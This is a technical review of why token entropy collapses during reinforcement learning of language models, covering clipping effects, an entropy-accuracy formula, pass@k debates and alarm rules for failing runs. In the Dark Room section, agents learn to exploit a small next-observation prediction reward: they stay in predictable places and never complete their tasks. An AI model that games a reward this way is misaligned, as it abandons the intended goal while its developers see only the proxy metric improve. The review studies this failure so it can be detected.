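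Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found much weaker agreement. They recorded both forms of the covariance in five training set-ups and found generally small rank correlations with the measured step-to-step change in entropy. They suspect that the optimiser weakens the correlation. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step by the recent history of its gradients. Noise may also contribute, because every batch contains different prompts.

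*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that when probabilities change continuously, entropy changes at a rate of exactly −Cov(ln π, rate of change of ln π). This holds for any network and any optimiser, so the doubtful step is the assumption that each action's score moves in proportion to its own advantage. The paper also describes a case where shared weights break that assumption. If the gradients of all the sampled answers point in similar directions, and those of the penalised answers are large enough, an update lowers the probability of every sampled answer, including the rewarded ones.

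The covariance therefore explains well why entropy gradually falls over hundreds of updates, but developers could not rely on it to predict how the next update will change entropy.

### How the two clipping bounds act

With the usual ε of 0.2, clipping sets an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability for rewarded tokens, and a lower bound of 0.8 for penalised ones. Both bounds act mainly on rare tokens.

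The upper bound is 1.2 times a token's starting probability, so a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. If a rewarded token starts at 0.01, its reward stops raising its probability after 0.012. The net effect of the upper bound is to lower entropy, because it limits increases in the probability of rare rewarded tokens, which would have raised entropy, but doesn't limit increases for common ones.

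The lower bound stops the penalty on a token once its probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.008. That takes a drop of only 0.23 in the token's score relative to the others. A token at 0.99 would have to fall to 0.79 before the bound applied, which takes a relative drop of 3.3. The lower bound therefore mostly protects rare penalised tokens. Losing those tokens would have lowered entropy, so the bound's net effect is to raise entropy.

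*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves the two effects in its title for a tabular model in which one token dominates. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof requires the top token to have a probability of about 98.7% or more. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token's probability exceeded 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof does not cover positions where no token dominates, which hold much of the entropy, so the case for these effects in real models depends on experiments.

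### Training on random rewards

In ordinary training, the effect of clipping is hard to separate from that of learning. Park and colleagues removed the effect of learning by rewarding answers at random. With random rewards and no clipping, updates that raise an answer's probability and updates that lower it would cancel on average, so any systematic drift in entropy has to come from clipping.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with several pairs of clipping bounds, averaging three runs for each pair. Tightening the upper bound lowered entropy and loosening it raised entropy. The lower bound had the opposite effect. With the usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper bound had the larger effect, so entropy fell. Random rewards also reduced entropy in models from the Llama and Olmo families. In a network with freshly initialised weights, which gave tokens almost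 uniform probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant, as expected if the effect depends on a dominant token.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether clipping changes entropy in the predicted directions with real rewards and AdamW. They copied a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimiser state after the first update, then gave the copies second updates that differed only in clipping. Switching on the upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and switching on the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006 nats. These changes come from a single update, but they match the predicted directions in a real network with shared weights.

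In the random-reward experiment, entropy fell even though there was nothing to learn. The cause was the clipping bounds, which developers often leave at their default values. Anyone monitoring entropy as a warning sign therefore can't treat a fall as proof of learning, and the speed of the fall depends partly on those bounds.

Clipping is only part of the cause, however. With only the lower bound kept, entropy rose under random rewards, but it fell when Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on real rewards. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update for each batch of sampled answers. The new and old probabilities are then identical when the update is computed, so neither bound can apply. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly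 zero, mostly within the first 50 steps, much as it did with eight updates per batch.

Xu and colleagues also estimated how much each token's update raised or lowered entropy. During those 50 steps, the decreases far outweighed the increases. In a run with a looser upper bound, the updates that the upper bound still blocked would mostly have raised entropy, and those that the lower bound blocked would mostly have lowered it. This agrees with Park and colleagues, though the estimates rely on the same tabular assumption.

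### Three settings that change the fall

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. Each batch had 256 problems, with 16 sampled answers per problem and up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Before training, the model's token entropy on a sample of these problems was 0.366 nats. The table shows the smoothed entropy at the end of training.

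| Tokens used in training | Lower bound | Upper bound | Updates per batch | Final token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.118 |
| All | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.023 |
| All | 0.80 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.018 |
| All | 0.80 | 1.28 | 4 | 0.539 |
| All | 0.72 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.88 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.047 |
| All | none | none | 4 | 0.067 |
| Zero or positive advantage only | 0.80 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.015 |
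| Zero or negative advantage only | 0.80 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.884 |

Of the three settings, the clipping thresholds had the largest effect. Raising the upper bound from 1.20 to 1.28 left entropy thirty times higher, and above its starting value. Changing the lower bound also moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues predict, but by much less. Removing both bounds left more entropy than the default, which is consistent with the upper bound having the stronger effect.

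The number of updates per batch also affects how fast entropy changes. Developers often split a batch of sampled answers into parts and update the model on each part in turn. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the bounds begin to apply. More updates made entropy fall faster under the default bounds and rise faster with the looser upper bound. Part of this effect may come from more training, because a run with four updates per batch takes four times as many steps as a run with one.

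The difference between one and two updates per batch would be enough to make an entropy alarm misleading. Verma's suggested floor of 0.10 nats lies between the two runs' final entropy values, so an alarm set there would be active at the end of only one run. Yet the runs' best checkpoints had similar average scores on the mathematics tests, 44.1% and 44.8%.

With one update per batch, entropy stayed far higher in Jin and colleagues' runs than in Xu and colleagues' runs, although both groups used the same model and problems. Xu and colleagues list a learning rate 2.8 times higher and much smaller batches for their single-update runs, and either difference could explain the gap.

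The third driver is the diversity of the training problems. Jin and colleagues grouped the problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity and built subsets from the largest clusters. They compared these with random subsets of the same size, which should be more varied. All these runs used one update per batch.

| Problems in the subset | Final entropy, largest clusters (nats) | Final entropy, random draw (nats) |
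|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Entropy ended lower with smaller subsets, and in four of the five pairs it ended lower with the clustered subset. The evidence on size is stronger, because the differences within pairs are small and the clustered subset would end lower in at least four of five pairs 19% of the time by chance. But size is an imperfect measure of diversity. In a run of a given length, the model trains on each problem more often when there are fewer problems, and this repetition could explain some or all of the effect of size.

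### Rewarded and penalised tokens

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages drive the fall in entropy. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so rewarding them sharpens the distribution, while penalising them flattens it by moving probability to the alternatives.

The last two rows of the first table support this account. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages produced the lowest entropy of any run, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages raised it to more than twice its starting value. When Jin and colleagues also ignored a small random share of the positive-advantage tokens, entropy ended at 0.058 nats instead of 0.018. Several remedies for entropy collapse reduce the weight of positive-advantage tokens or of tokens with high covariance.

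This seems to conflict with the two-action example. If training there updates on one sampled action at a time with the vanilla gradient, nine-tenths of the expected fall in entropy comes from penalising the rare wrong action when the model samples it. But GRPO penalises every token in a wrong answer, and most of those are tokens the model considered likely, so lowering their probability raises entropy.

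The covariance can be read as the net effect of rewards sharpening the distribution and penalties flattening it. If right and wrong answers contained equally likely tokens, the two effects would roughly cancel, as they do on average with unclipped random rewards. Entropy falls when right answers contain likelier tokens than wrong ones.

The account holds only partly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Jin and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on that model, more updates per batch again lowered entropy. But training it only on tokens with zero or negative advantages raised the average probability of both its right and wrong answers.

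## Whether falling entropy forecasts a limit on performance

Knowing why token entropy falls does not tell a developer how much further a run can improve. Cui and colleagues proposed a formula that would. It gives a model's accuracy on validation problems, R, from its token entropy, H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b are fitted to measurements, and a is positive, so accuracy rises as entropy falls. Since e raised to the entropy is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy, accuracy falls linearly as that number grows. The number is smallest at zero entropy, where it equals one, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that training gains accuracy by using up entropy and that progress stops when no entropy is left.

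If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 23.6% at 0.6 nats, 37.9% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. A developer whose run had reached 0.1 nats would know that more training of the same kind could add at most 2.1 points. That warning would be valuable because a flattened accuracy curve may still rise later.

### How well the formula fits

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs on the 11 base models described earlier, using five mathematics tests and two coding tests. They measured accuracy every four training steps, and two constants, a and b, were enough to describe more than 200 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve, so the researchers infer that a and b depend on the model and its training data but not on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.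 In principle, a developer could therefore estimate a large model's ceiling from runs on smaller ones.

They also tested the formula as a forecast. They fitted it to the first 36 steps (about nine measurements) of runs on Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

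This is a weaker forecast than it appears, because the formula converts entropy into accuracy but does not predict entropy itself. To predict the accuracy at step 200, a developer needs the entropy at step 200. With early measurements alone, a developer can predict only the ceiling. Cui and colleagues also do not compare the formula with a simpler method, such as extrapolating the accuracy curve. Most of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 updates. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, even if neither affects the other.

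The exponential shape is also hard to verify. Between 0 and 0.4 nats, exp(H) differs from a straight line by at most 5% of its range. If accuracy rose by 20 points over that interval, the two shapes would differ by no more than one point, which is about the size of the prediction errors.

### Runs that collapse early

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that runs that lost entropy quickly ended with lower accuracy than a run that lost it slowly. If one curve related entropy to performance for a given model and dataset, the faster runs should have reached the same limit sooner. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. With one update per batch of sampled answers, entropy declined gradually and test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. With two or four updates per batch, entropy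 dropped to very small values within a few steps and accuracy stopped improving consistently. The run with one update eventually overtook the others, reaching 69.2% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, after 2,700 steps.

Entropy seems to have predicted the final result better than early accuracy did, since the eventual winner was slower at first. But extra updates also mean training on outdated answers. He, Liu and colleagues showed that smaller update batches did not cause the damage, because runs with equally small batches but only one update each kept their entropy and did better. They attribute the damage to the outdated answers. If they are right, the collapse could be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

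Their comparison of entropy bonuses avoids this difficulty. A bonus weight of 0.005 kept entropy higher than a weight of 0.001 did and gave better test accuracy. This is more direct evidence that preventing collapse helps, though it comes from two runs.

### Correlations on seven tests

Jin and colleagues measured how entropy and performance varied together in models they had trained only on mathematics. The table gives Spearman correlations of entropy with accuracy (averaged over 64 answers per problem) and with pass@64.

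| Test | Subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | Mathematics | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva | Mathematics | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | +0.63 | −0.32 |

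If accuracy followed the formula exactly, every correlation in the accuracy column would be −1. Only LiveCodeBench comes close, even though the training contained no coding problems. Noise could explain some of the weak correlations. Once entropy and accuracy have both levelled off, the order of the remaining measurements is largely random, which pulls a rank correlation towards zero. But noise is a poor explanation for the +0.63 on IF-Eval, where higher entropy went with better performance.

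Jin and colleagues also tested whether accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. In one run, they switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below its value before training. Entropy fell sharply, then returned to its starting value and fluctuated around it. According to the formula, accuracy should have returned to its starting value too, but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the ordinary run, where entropy collapsed. An alarm triggered by the early drop would have gone off in both runs. The result contradicts the idea that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate, though it comes from one model and a test of only 30 problems.

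Their results also conflict with the Skywork finding on repeated updates. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four changed average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one point. Average pass@64 did fall, so the extra updates hurt performance only when the model had many attempts.

### Six methods compared

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods that affect entropy in different ways. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, with one run per method and size. The table shows MATH500 results as percentages, with accuracy based on one answer per problem.

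| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained by RLVR | 48.6 | 92.8 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 72.8 (before failure) | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training, within the first quarter of the run at the smaller size. It still scored 61.0% and 71.0%, within three points of GRPO at both sizes. Each score has a standard error of about two points on 500 problems, so the differences are small. A developer who stopped the GTPO runs when their entropy collapsed would have gained little accuracy by switching to GRPO.

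The worst failure was in the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run, whose accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. (The paper's results table lists 72.8% for the same step 3,600 without explaining the difference.) The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates in this period carried no learning signal, because the sampled answers all earned the same reward. Yu and colleagues identify the failure by answer length, missing final answers and reward variance, all of which are easy to log. They describe these changes as coinciding with the drop in accuracy, so the run does not show that any of them would have given advance warning.

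### Lowering entropy on purpose

If losing entropy were enough to improve a model, training could reward confidence without checking any answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such rewards: low token entropy, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the KL divergence of a uniform distribution from the model's. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three lower entropy.

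Most of the base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below their starting accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 by step 20 and fell to 261 by step 40. Counting correct answers in any format, the totals at those three points were 291, 289 and 261. (The paper prints 235 for the last total, but its breakdown adds up to 261 correct and 235 wrong.) The model was already finding the right answers, so the early gain came entirely from presenting them in the required format. The confidence rewards favoured low entropy in both phases, so a developer could not have used a fall in entropy to tell whether the model was improving or declining.

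Rewarding confidence tends to strengthen whatever answer a model already favours. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, this training would probably make it settle on the wrong one. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its extensive earlier training in mathematics. That earlier training may have helped by making the model's favoured answer right more often.

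Entropy before training was a better predictor in this study. Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained each blend to be more confident. The four blends that started at 0.489 nats or more all improved clearly, while the two at 0.436 and 0.377 improved little or not at all. However, the blends with lower entropy also contained more of the instruction-tuned version, which was already better at following the required format, so starting entropy may only have reflected how much of that skill each blend had left to gain.

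Jin and colleagues lowered entropy by giving the entropy bonus a negative weight, which made the model more overconfident than ordinary GRPO did. Positive weights made it less overconfident. Across four weights, the more a run's entropy collapsed, the more overconfident the model was. Ordinary training also narrowed the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so the model's confidence became less useful for telling them apart. Entropy tracked this loss of calibration more consistently than it tracked accuracy.

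### A description of one recipe

The evidence supports the formula as a description of one kind of training. Cui and colleagues used no entropy bonus or KL penalty and kept the usual clipping bounds. They accept that the relationship may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with data that the current model did not generate.

The formula cannot be read as a causal law, because Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the entropy they imposed and the resulting performance. Their KL-Cov method kept entropy at more than ten times the level at which the ordinary run settled, and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven mathematics tests from 45.8% to 52.2%. An entropy bonus also kept entropy stable but did not beat the other baselines, and a KL penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse*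 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training on few examples, where several methods kept entropy at a moderate level but performed much worse than the paper's own method, which also controls how entropy changes over time.

Part of the correlation could arise because improving accuracy itself lowers average entropy. Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was generally higher in wrong answers than in right ones, even for the same questions. Suppose wrong answers average 0.4 nats and right answers 0.2. If the share of right answers rises from 40% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.26 nats, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied. This effect can't explain the whole correlation, because entropy in many runs falls to nearly zero, well below what a change in the share of right answers could produce.

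Low entropy could still plausibly limit learning, but how much depends on what the model has become certain of. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, without entropy control, a model's entropy limits the size of its policy gradient. With two actions, one right and one wrong, the vanilla gradient on the right action's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that action. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a model that is nearly certain of the wrong action learns very slowly. The gradient is just as small when the model is nearly certain of the right action, but then it has little left to learn.

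### One attempt or many

The formula concerns accuracy with a single answer. A related debate is whether RLVR reduces the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces the debate to Yue and colleagues (2025), who tested six RLVR algorithms. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the base models overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find and does not add new ones.

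Training can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@k if the model gets better at easier problems and worse at harder ones. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the success rate to 95% on the easier problem and lowers it to zero on the harder one, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

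*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, like the harder one in this example. With a 2% success rate and eight sampled answers, there is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. The paper finds that its remedy helps mostly by preserving the model's ability to solve such problems. Its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics tests.

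Some researchers have replied to Yue and colleagues that training can also add abilities. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, one group argues that longer training on more varied subjects extends the range of problems a model can solve. Another argues that RLVR increases the share of answers with valid reasoning. This matters because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. The paper itself treats the crossover as a redistribution of success across prompts, not as an absolute limit on the base model's abilities.

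*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model could not solve became solvable during training. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts also raised pass@256 above the base model's score, whereas training on problems with more successes could lower it. The second result is stronger evidence because a problem that appears newly solvable may have been solvable all along. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of solving the problem in a fresh set of 256, even without further training.

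In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, both effects seem to have occurred at different times. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as a period of discovery followed by one of sharpening. The early rise in both scores is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper whose title claims that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. RLVR can evidently raise both averages for a time, although it often reduces pass@k at large k if training continues or concentrates on problems the model already solves.

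Token entropy is only a rough guide to when this happens. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, GTPO had nearly zero entropy and the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, 7.2 and 5.2 points below the untrained models. But Clip-Cov also finished with one of the lowest entropies at 3 billion parameters, and its pass@64 was slightly above the untrained model's. Pass@64 was more closely related to how much of the original variety in solution strategies each trained model retained, which Yu and colleagues measured by grouping valid correct answers by strategy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81 across six methods at the smaller size and 1.00 across five at the larger. These are small samples with one run per method, and Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

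## Alarm rules tested on reinforcement learning runs

An alarm rule can be useful even if entropy cannot forecast a model's final accuracy, because it only has to go off in runs that are about to fail and stay quiet in the others. Most rules proposed for reinforcement learning are based on a few training curves. The Dark Room study chose a rule, applied it unchanged to fourteen other runs and counted the errors.

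### The spread of rewards

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an early proposal in *RAGEN*, the predecessor of *RAGEN-2*. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Bandit, a single-turn choice between options with random payoffs. In each iteration, the agent made 16 attempts from each of 8 starting states. Several runs improved at first and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, the agent reasoned in varied ways about what the options might pay, but later it repeated one template. *RAGEN* calls this failure the Echo Trap.

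They looked for signs of it in the standard deviation of the rewards, the entropy of the outputs and the size of the gradient. The table gives the training steps they report for the PPO runs.

| Task | Spread of rewards falls | Mean reward turns | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 40 | 90 (collapse) | 90 |
| Bandit | 70 (lowest point) | 120 (peak) | 170 |
| Sokoban | 10 | 10 (collapse) | 110 |

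The spread of rewards gave 50 steps of warning on FrozenLake and Bandit, but none on Sokoban. Gradient spikes came too late to give any warning.

Even the 50 steps are hard to use. On Bandit, the mean reward kept rising during them, so a developer who stopped the run at step 70 would have lost that improvement. A narrow spread in reward is also a normal result of success. If an agent passes a task with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], which is 0.5 when the agent passes half the time and 0.22 when it passes either 5% or 95% of the time. A developer would need the mean reward to tell the last two cases apart. Even then, the mean might not show whether a narrow spread is a warning sign, because the spread on FrozenLake fell while performance was close to its best.

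There is some evidence that the spread is connected with the cause of collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 75% of FrozenLake starting states with the widest spread, the run stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. With only the top 50%, it did not collapse.

Entropy declined steadily in the healthy run, GRPO on FrozenLake, but rose suddenly or swung erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. In *RAGEN-2*, entropy similarly spiked while mutual information fell. An alarm for falling entropy could therefore have gone off in the healthy run and missed the failing ones. Wang and colleagues identified these patterns from finished curves and set no threshold, so their study does not show how often a rule based on them would be wrong.

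### How a small reward took over training

The Dark Room study is by Wang, an independent researcher outside the RAGEN team. Its agents worked mainly in ALFWorld, a simulated household controlled through text commands. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing otherwise. Because successes were rare at first, Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step.

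This extra reward looks harmless because it can total at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for completing the task. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first.

The trouble comes from how GRPO calculates advantages. In Wang's set-up, each step is a separate training sample, and a group of four episodes supplies up to 200 of them. GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all these samples. Suppose all four episodes fail, and the prediction score rises from 0 to 1 at two steps and drops back to 0 at two others. Two samples then have a reward of 0.1, two have −0.1 and 196 have zero. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the four nonzero samples have advantages of ±7.1. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard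 deviation cancels the change of scale.

If one of the episodes had succeeded, its reward of 10 would have made the standard deviation roughly fifty times larger or more, and the prediction reward would hardly have counted. In a group where every attempt fails, prediction is almost the only thing left to reward. (A penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions also contributes, but Wang's baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed.)

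The measurements fit this explanation. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages in failed groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. When advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, they stayed around ±0.1.

Agents then learned to stay where they could predict the next observation. This made success rarer and produced more groups in which every attempt failed, which reinforced the behavior. Eventually their predictions were perfect, but every episode ran to the 50-step limit without the task being completed. A collapsed agent with 1.7 billion parameters visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so a developer who checked only for errors would have thought it the better agent.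 The study is named after a neuroscience puzzle about why an animal that wants to avoid surprises does not simply stay in a dark room.

Wang tested the explanation by removing one component at a time from a run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Over the last six evaluations, the run with the prediction reward averaged 1.0% success. Dropping the division by the standard deviation raised this to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% for a run without the prediction reward. Keeping the division but excluding failed groups from the update gave 39.6%. This is strong evidence that the normalisation caused the collapse, though each variant had only one run.

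### Why the alarm has three conditions

Wang's alarm goes off when a run has met three conditions:

- Entropy has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
- Episode length has reached at least 95% of the maximum, which is 47.5 steps in ALFWorld.

The rule uses the run's history because these changes occur one after another. The history is especially important for entropy, which rose again after the collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on model size. A developer who checked only the current value could have mistaken a collapsed run for one that was exploring.

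Entropy alone would have raised several false alarms. It dropped to 0.095 in the run without standard-deviation normalisation while that run was succeeding. In a run that normalised the prediction reward separately and capped it, entropy fell to 0.094, but prediction accuracy was falling too and the run never collapsed. The lowest of these values, 0.04, came from a run in which Wang replaced the prediction reward with direct training on the correct prediction for each step, as in supervised learning. The run's success rate then rose from 28% to 59%.

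The other two conditions, prediction accuracy and episode length, probably account for most of the rule's ability to distinguish failing runs from healthy ones, because entropy also declines in healthy runs. Wang does not report how these two conditions would perform without entropy, so the study shows that entropy alone is insufficient but not that it is necessary.

Episode length also partly measures the failure that the rule is meant to forecast, since an episode can end early only if the agent completes the task. If successful episodes take 20 steps on average and failed ones take 50, an average of 47.5 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 8%. A fair test would compare the rule with a simple alarm on the success rate itself or on the share of groups in which every attempt fails. In the two runs where Wang logged this share during training, it rose before success reached zero and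 then stayed at 100%, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%.

Prediction accuracy can be measured only because these agents have to write predictions. A developer training a model on mathematics problems would need to track something else, such as the value of whichever secondary reward the model might be exploiting.

### Fourteen runs

Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze the rule and applied it once to the fourteen other runs available on a fixed date. Wang registered many predictions in advance, but the published excerpt from the registry does not include the alarm rule.

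Three of the fourteen runs collapsed, and the rule raised an alarm in all three, 73, 53 and 13 steps before they did. Wang dates a collapse to the first evaluation at which success drops to 6.5% or less and never recovers. In the run with the longest warning, the alarm went off at step 57 and the collapse came at step 130.

One of the eleven healthy runs set off the alarm. In that run, the agent earned a reward for reporting confidence. Its success rate during training matched the baseline's, but in a later test on 140 games it scored 38.6%, below the baseline average of 44.1%. Wang therefore counts at most one false alarm. "Healthy" means only that success did not stay at zero, so the group includes runs that performed poorly.

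The exact 95% confidence interval is 29% to 100% for the detection rate and 0.2% to 41% for the false-alarm rate. At the unfavourable end of both intervals, the alarm would be more likely to go off in a healthy run than in a failing one, but that combination is unlikely. If the four alarms had fallen on the fourteen runs at random, they would have included all three collapses only 1.1% of the time. The rule almost certainly responds to something that distinguishes failing runs from healthy ones, but its error rates remain very uncertain.

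The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent runs. All three collapses came from the same 4-billion-parameter model, task and reward, and the runs differed only in group size or in the reward's coefficient. Wang had also learned from two of the healthy runs that entropy alone was unreliable, so they were not a fresh test. Excluding them leaves one false alarm in nine and raises the upper limit to 48%.

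Wang did not score the rule on five later collapses, including two in WebShop, an online-shopping task, and one in a run that grouped steps differently. If the rule had caught these five as well as the earlier three, the lower confidence limit on its detection rate would have risen from 29% to 63%.

Wang excludes two other collapses because the rule was designed for collapses caused by a reward. Wang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the correct predictions in the same supervised way, without a prediction reward, and two of its three runs ended with no successes. In the run Wang measured in detail, responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per step, but episode length did not settle at the maximum, so the rule could not detect the failure. Entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, so an alarm on entropy alone might have caught it. A developer who doesn't know in advance how a run will fail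 would count both collapses as misses, which would make the record three out of five, with an interval of 15% to 95%.

The lead times also look better than they are, because success starts to decline before Wang's collapse point. In the four runs used to choose the thresholds, the decline began roughly 10 to 40 steps before the first evaluation with no successes, so the 13-step warning may have come after performance was visibly falling. This matters because no remedy worked once the decline had begun. Wang tried gradually reducing the prediction reward to zero in one run and, in another, removing the standard-deviation normalisation 70 steps after success had first reached zero. Removing the prediction reward earlier, while success was still rising, prevented the collapse. A late alarm could still save computing time or prompt the developer to return to an earlier checkpoint.

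### Rolling training back

*Long-MDR* makes that return automatic. Its rule averages entropy and the outcome score over a window of updates and compares these averages with those from the previous window. The alarm goes off if several checks in a row show that entropy has fallen by at least a set amount while the score has barely changed. The score measures only whether answers are correct, because bonuses and penalties for behaviour could hide a plateau.

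Waiting for a plateau delays the alarm. *Long-MDR* gives no values for the window size or the number of checks, but a window of five updates and three checks would need at least 12 updates of data, and the reported run had only 25. After the first five steps, generating the research trajectories for one update took about 25 minutes on average, so ten updates on a plateau would waste more than four hours.

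When the alarm went off, the program resumed training from the checkpoint at step 20, restoring both the model and the optimiser's state. It raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and reduced the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, the model drifted from its starting point more slowly, and its validation score rose above the original run's.

This is only one rescue, and the entropy bonus may not have caused it. The lower learning rate or the new random samples could also have helped. A second run resumed from the same checkpoint with the old settings would have helped separate these explanations. The turn limit also affects the score. The resumed run reached 42.3% with up to 75 turns of tool use, while *Long-MDR* reports 35.7% on the same benchmark with up to 50. Estimating how often the rule would roll back training unnecessarily would also require a set of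 healthy runs.

### Why fixed entropy levels do not transfer

Verma's claim of 30 to 100 steps of warning summarizes his own experience with small training runs. It is useful as advice on what to watch, but readers cannot check the lead time from his records. His plot of the search agent's entropy shows logged values only at certain points, such as the start and end of each run, and the curve between them is interpolated.

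The timing of a failure can also be uncertain. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per test. When he measured them again on 500, the best scores fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on one test and from 41.7% to 35.0% on the other, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped rank. An apparent drop in accuracy on the small test could easily have been noise, which would make any lead time measured from it meaningless.

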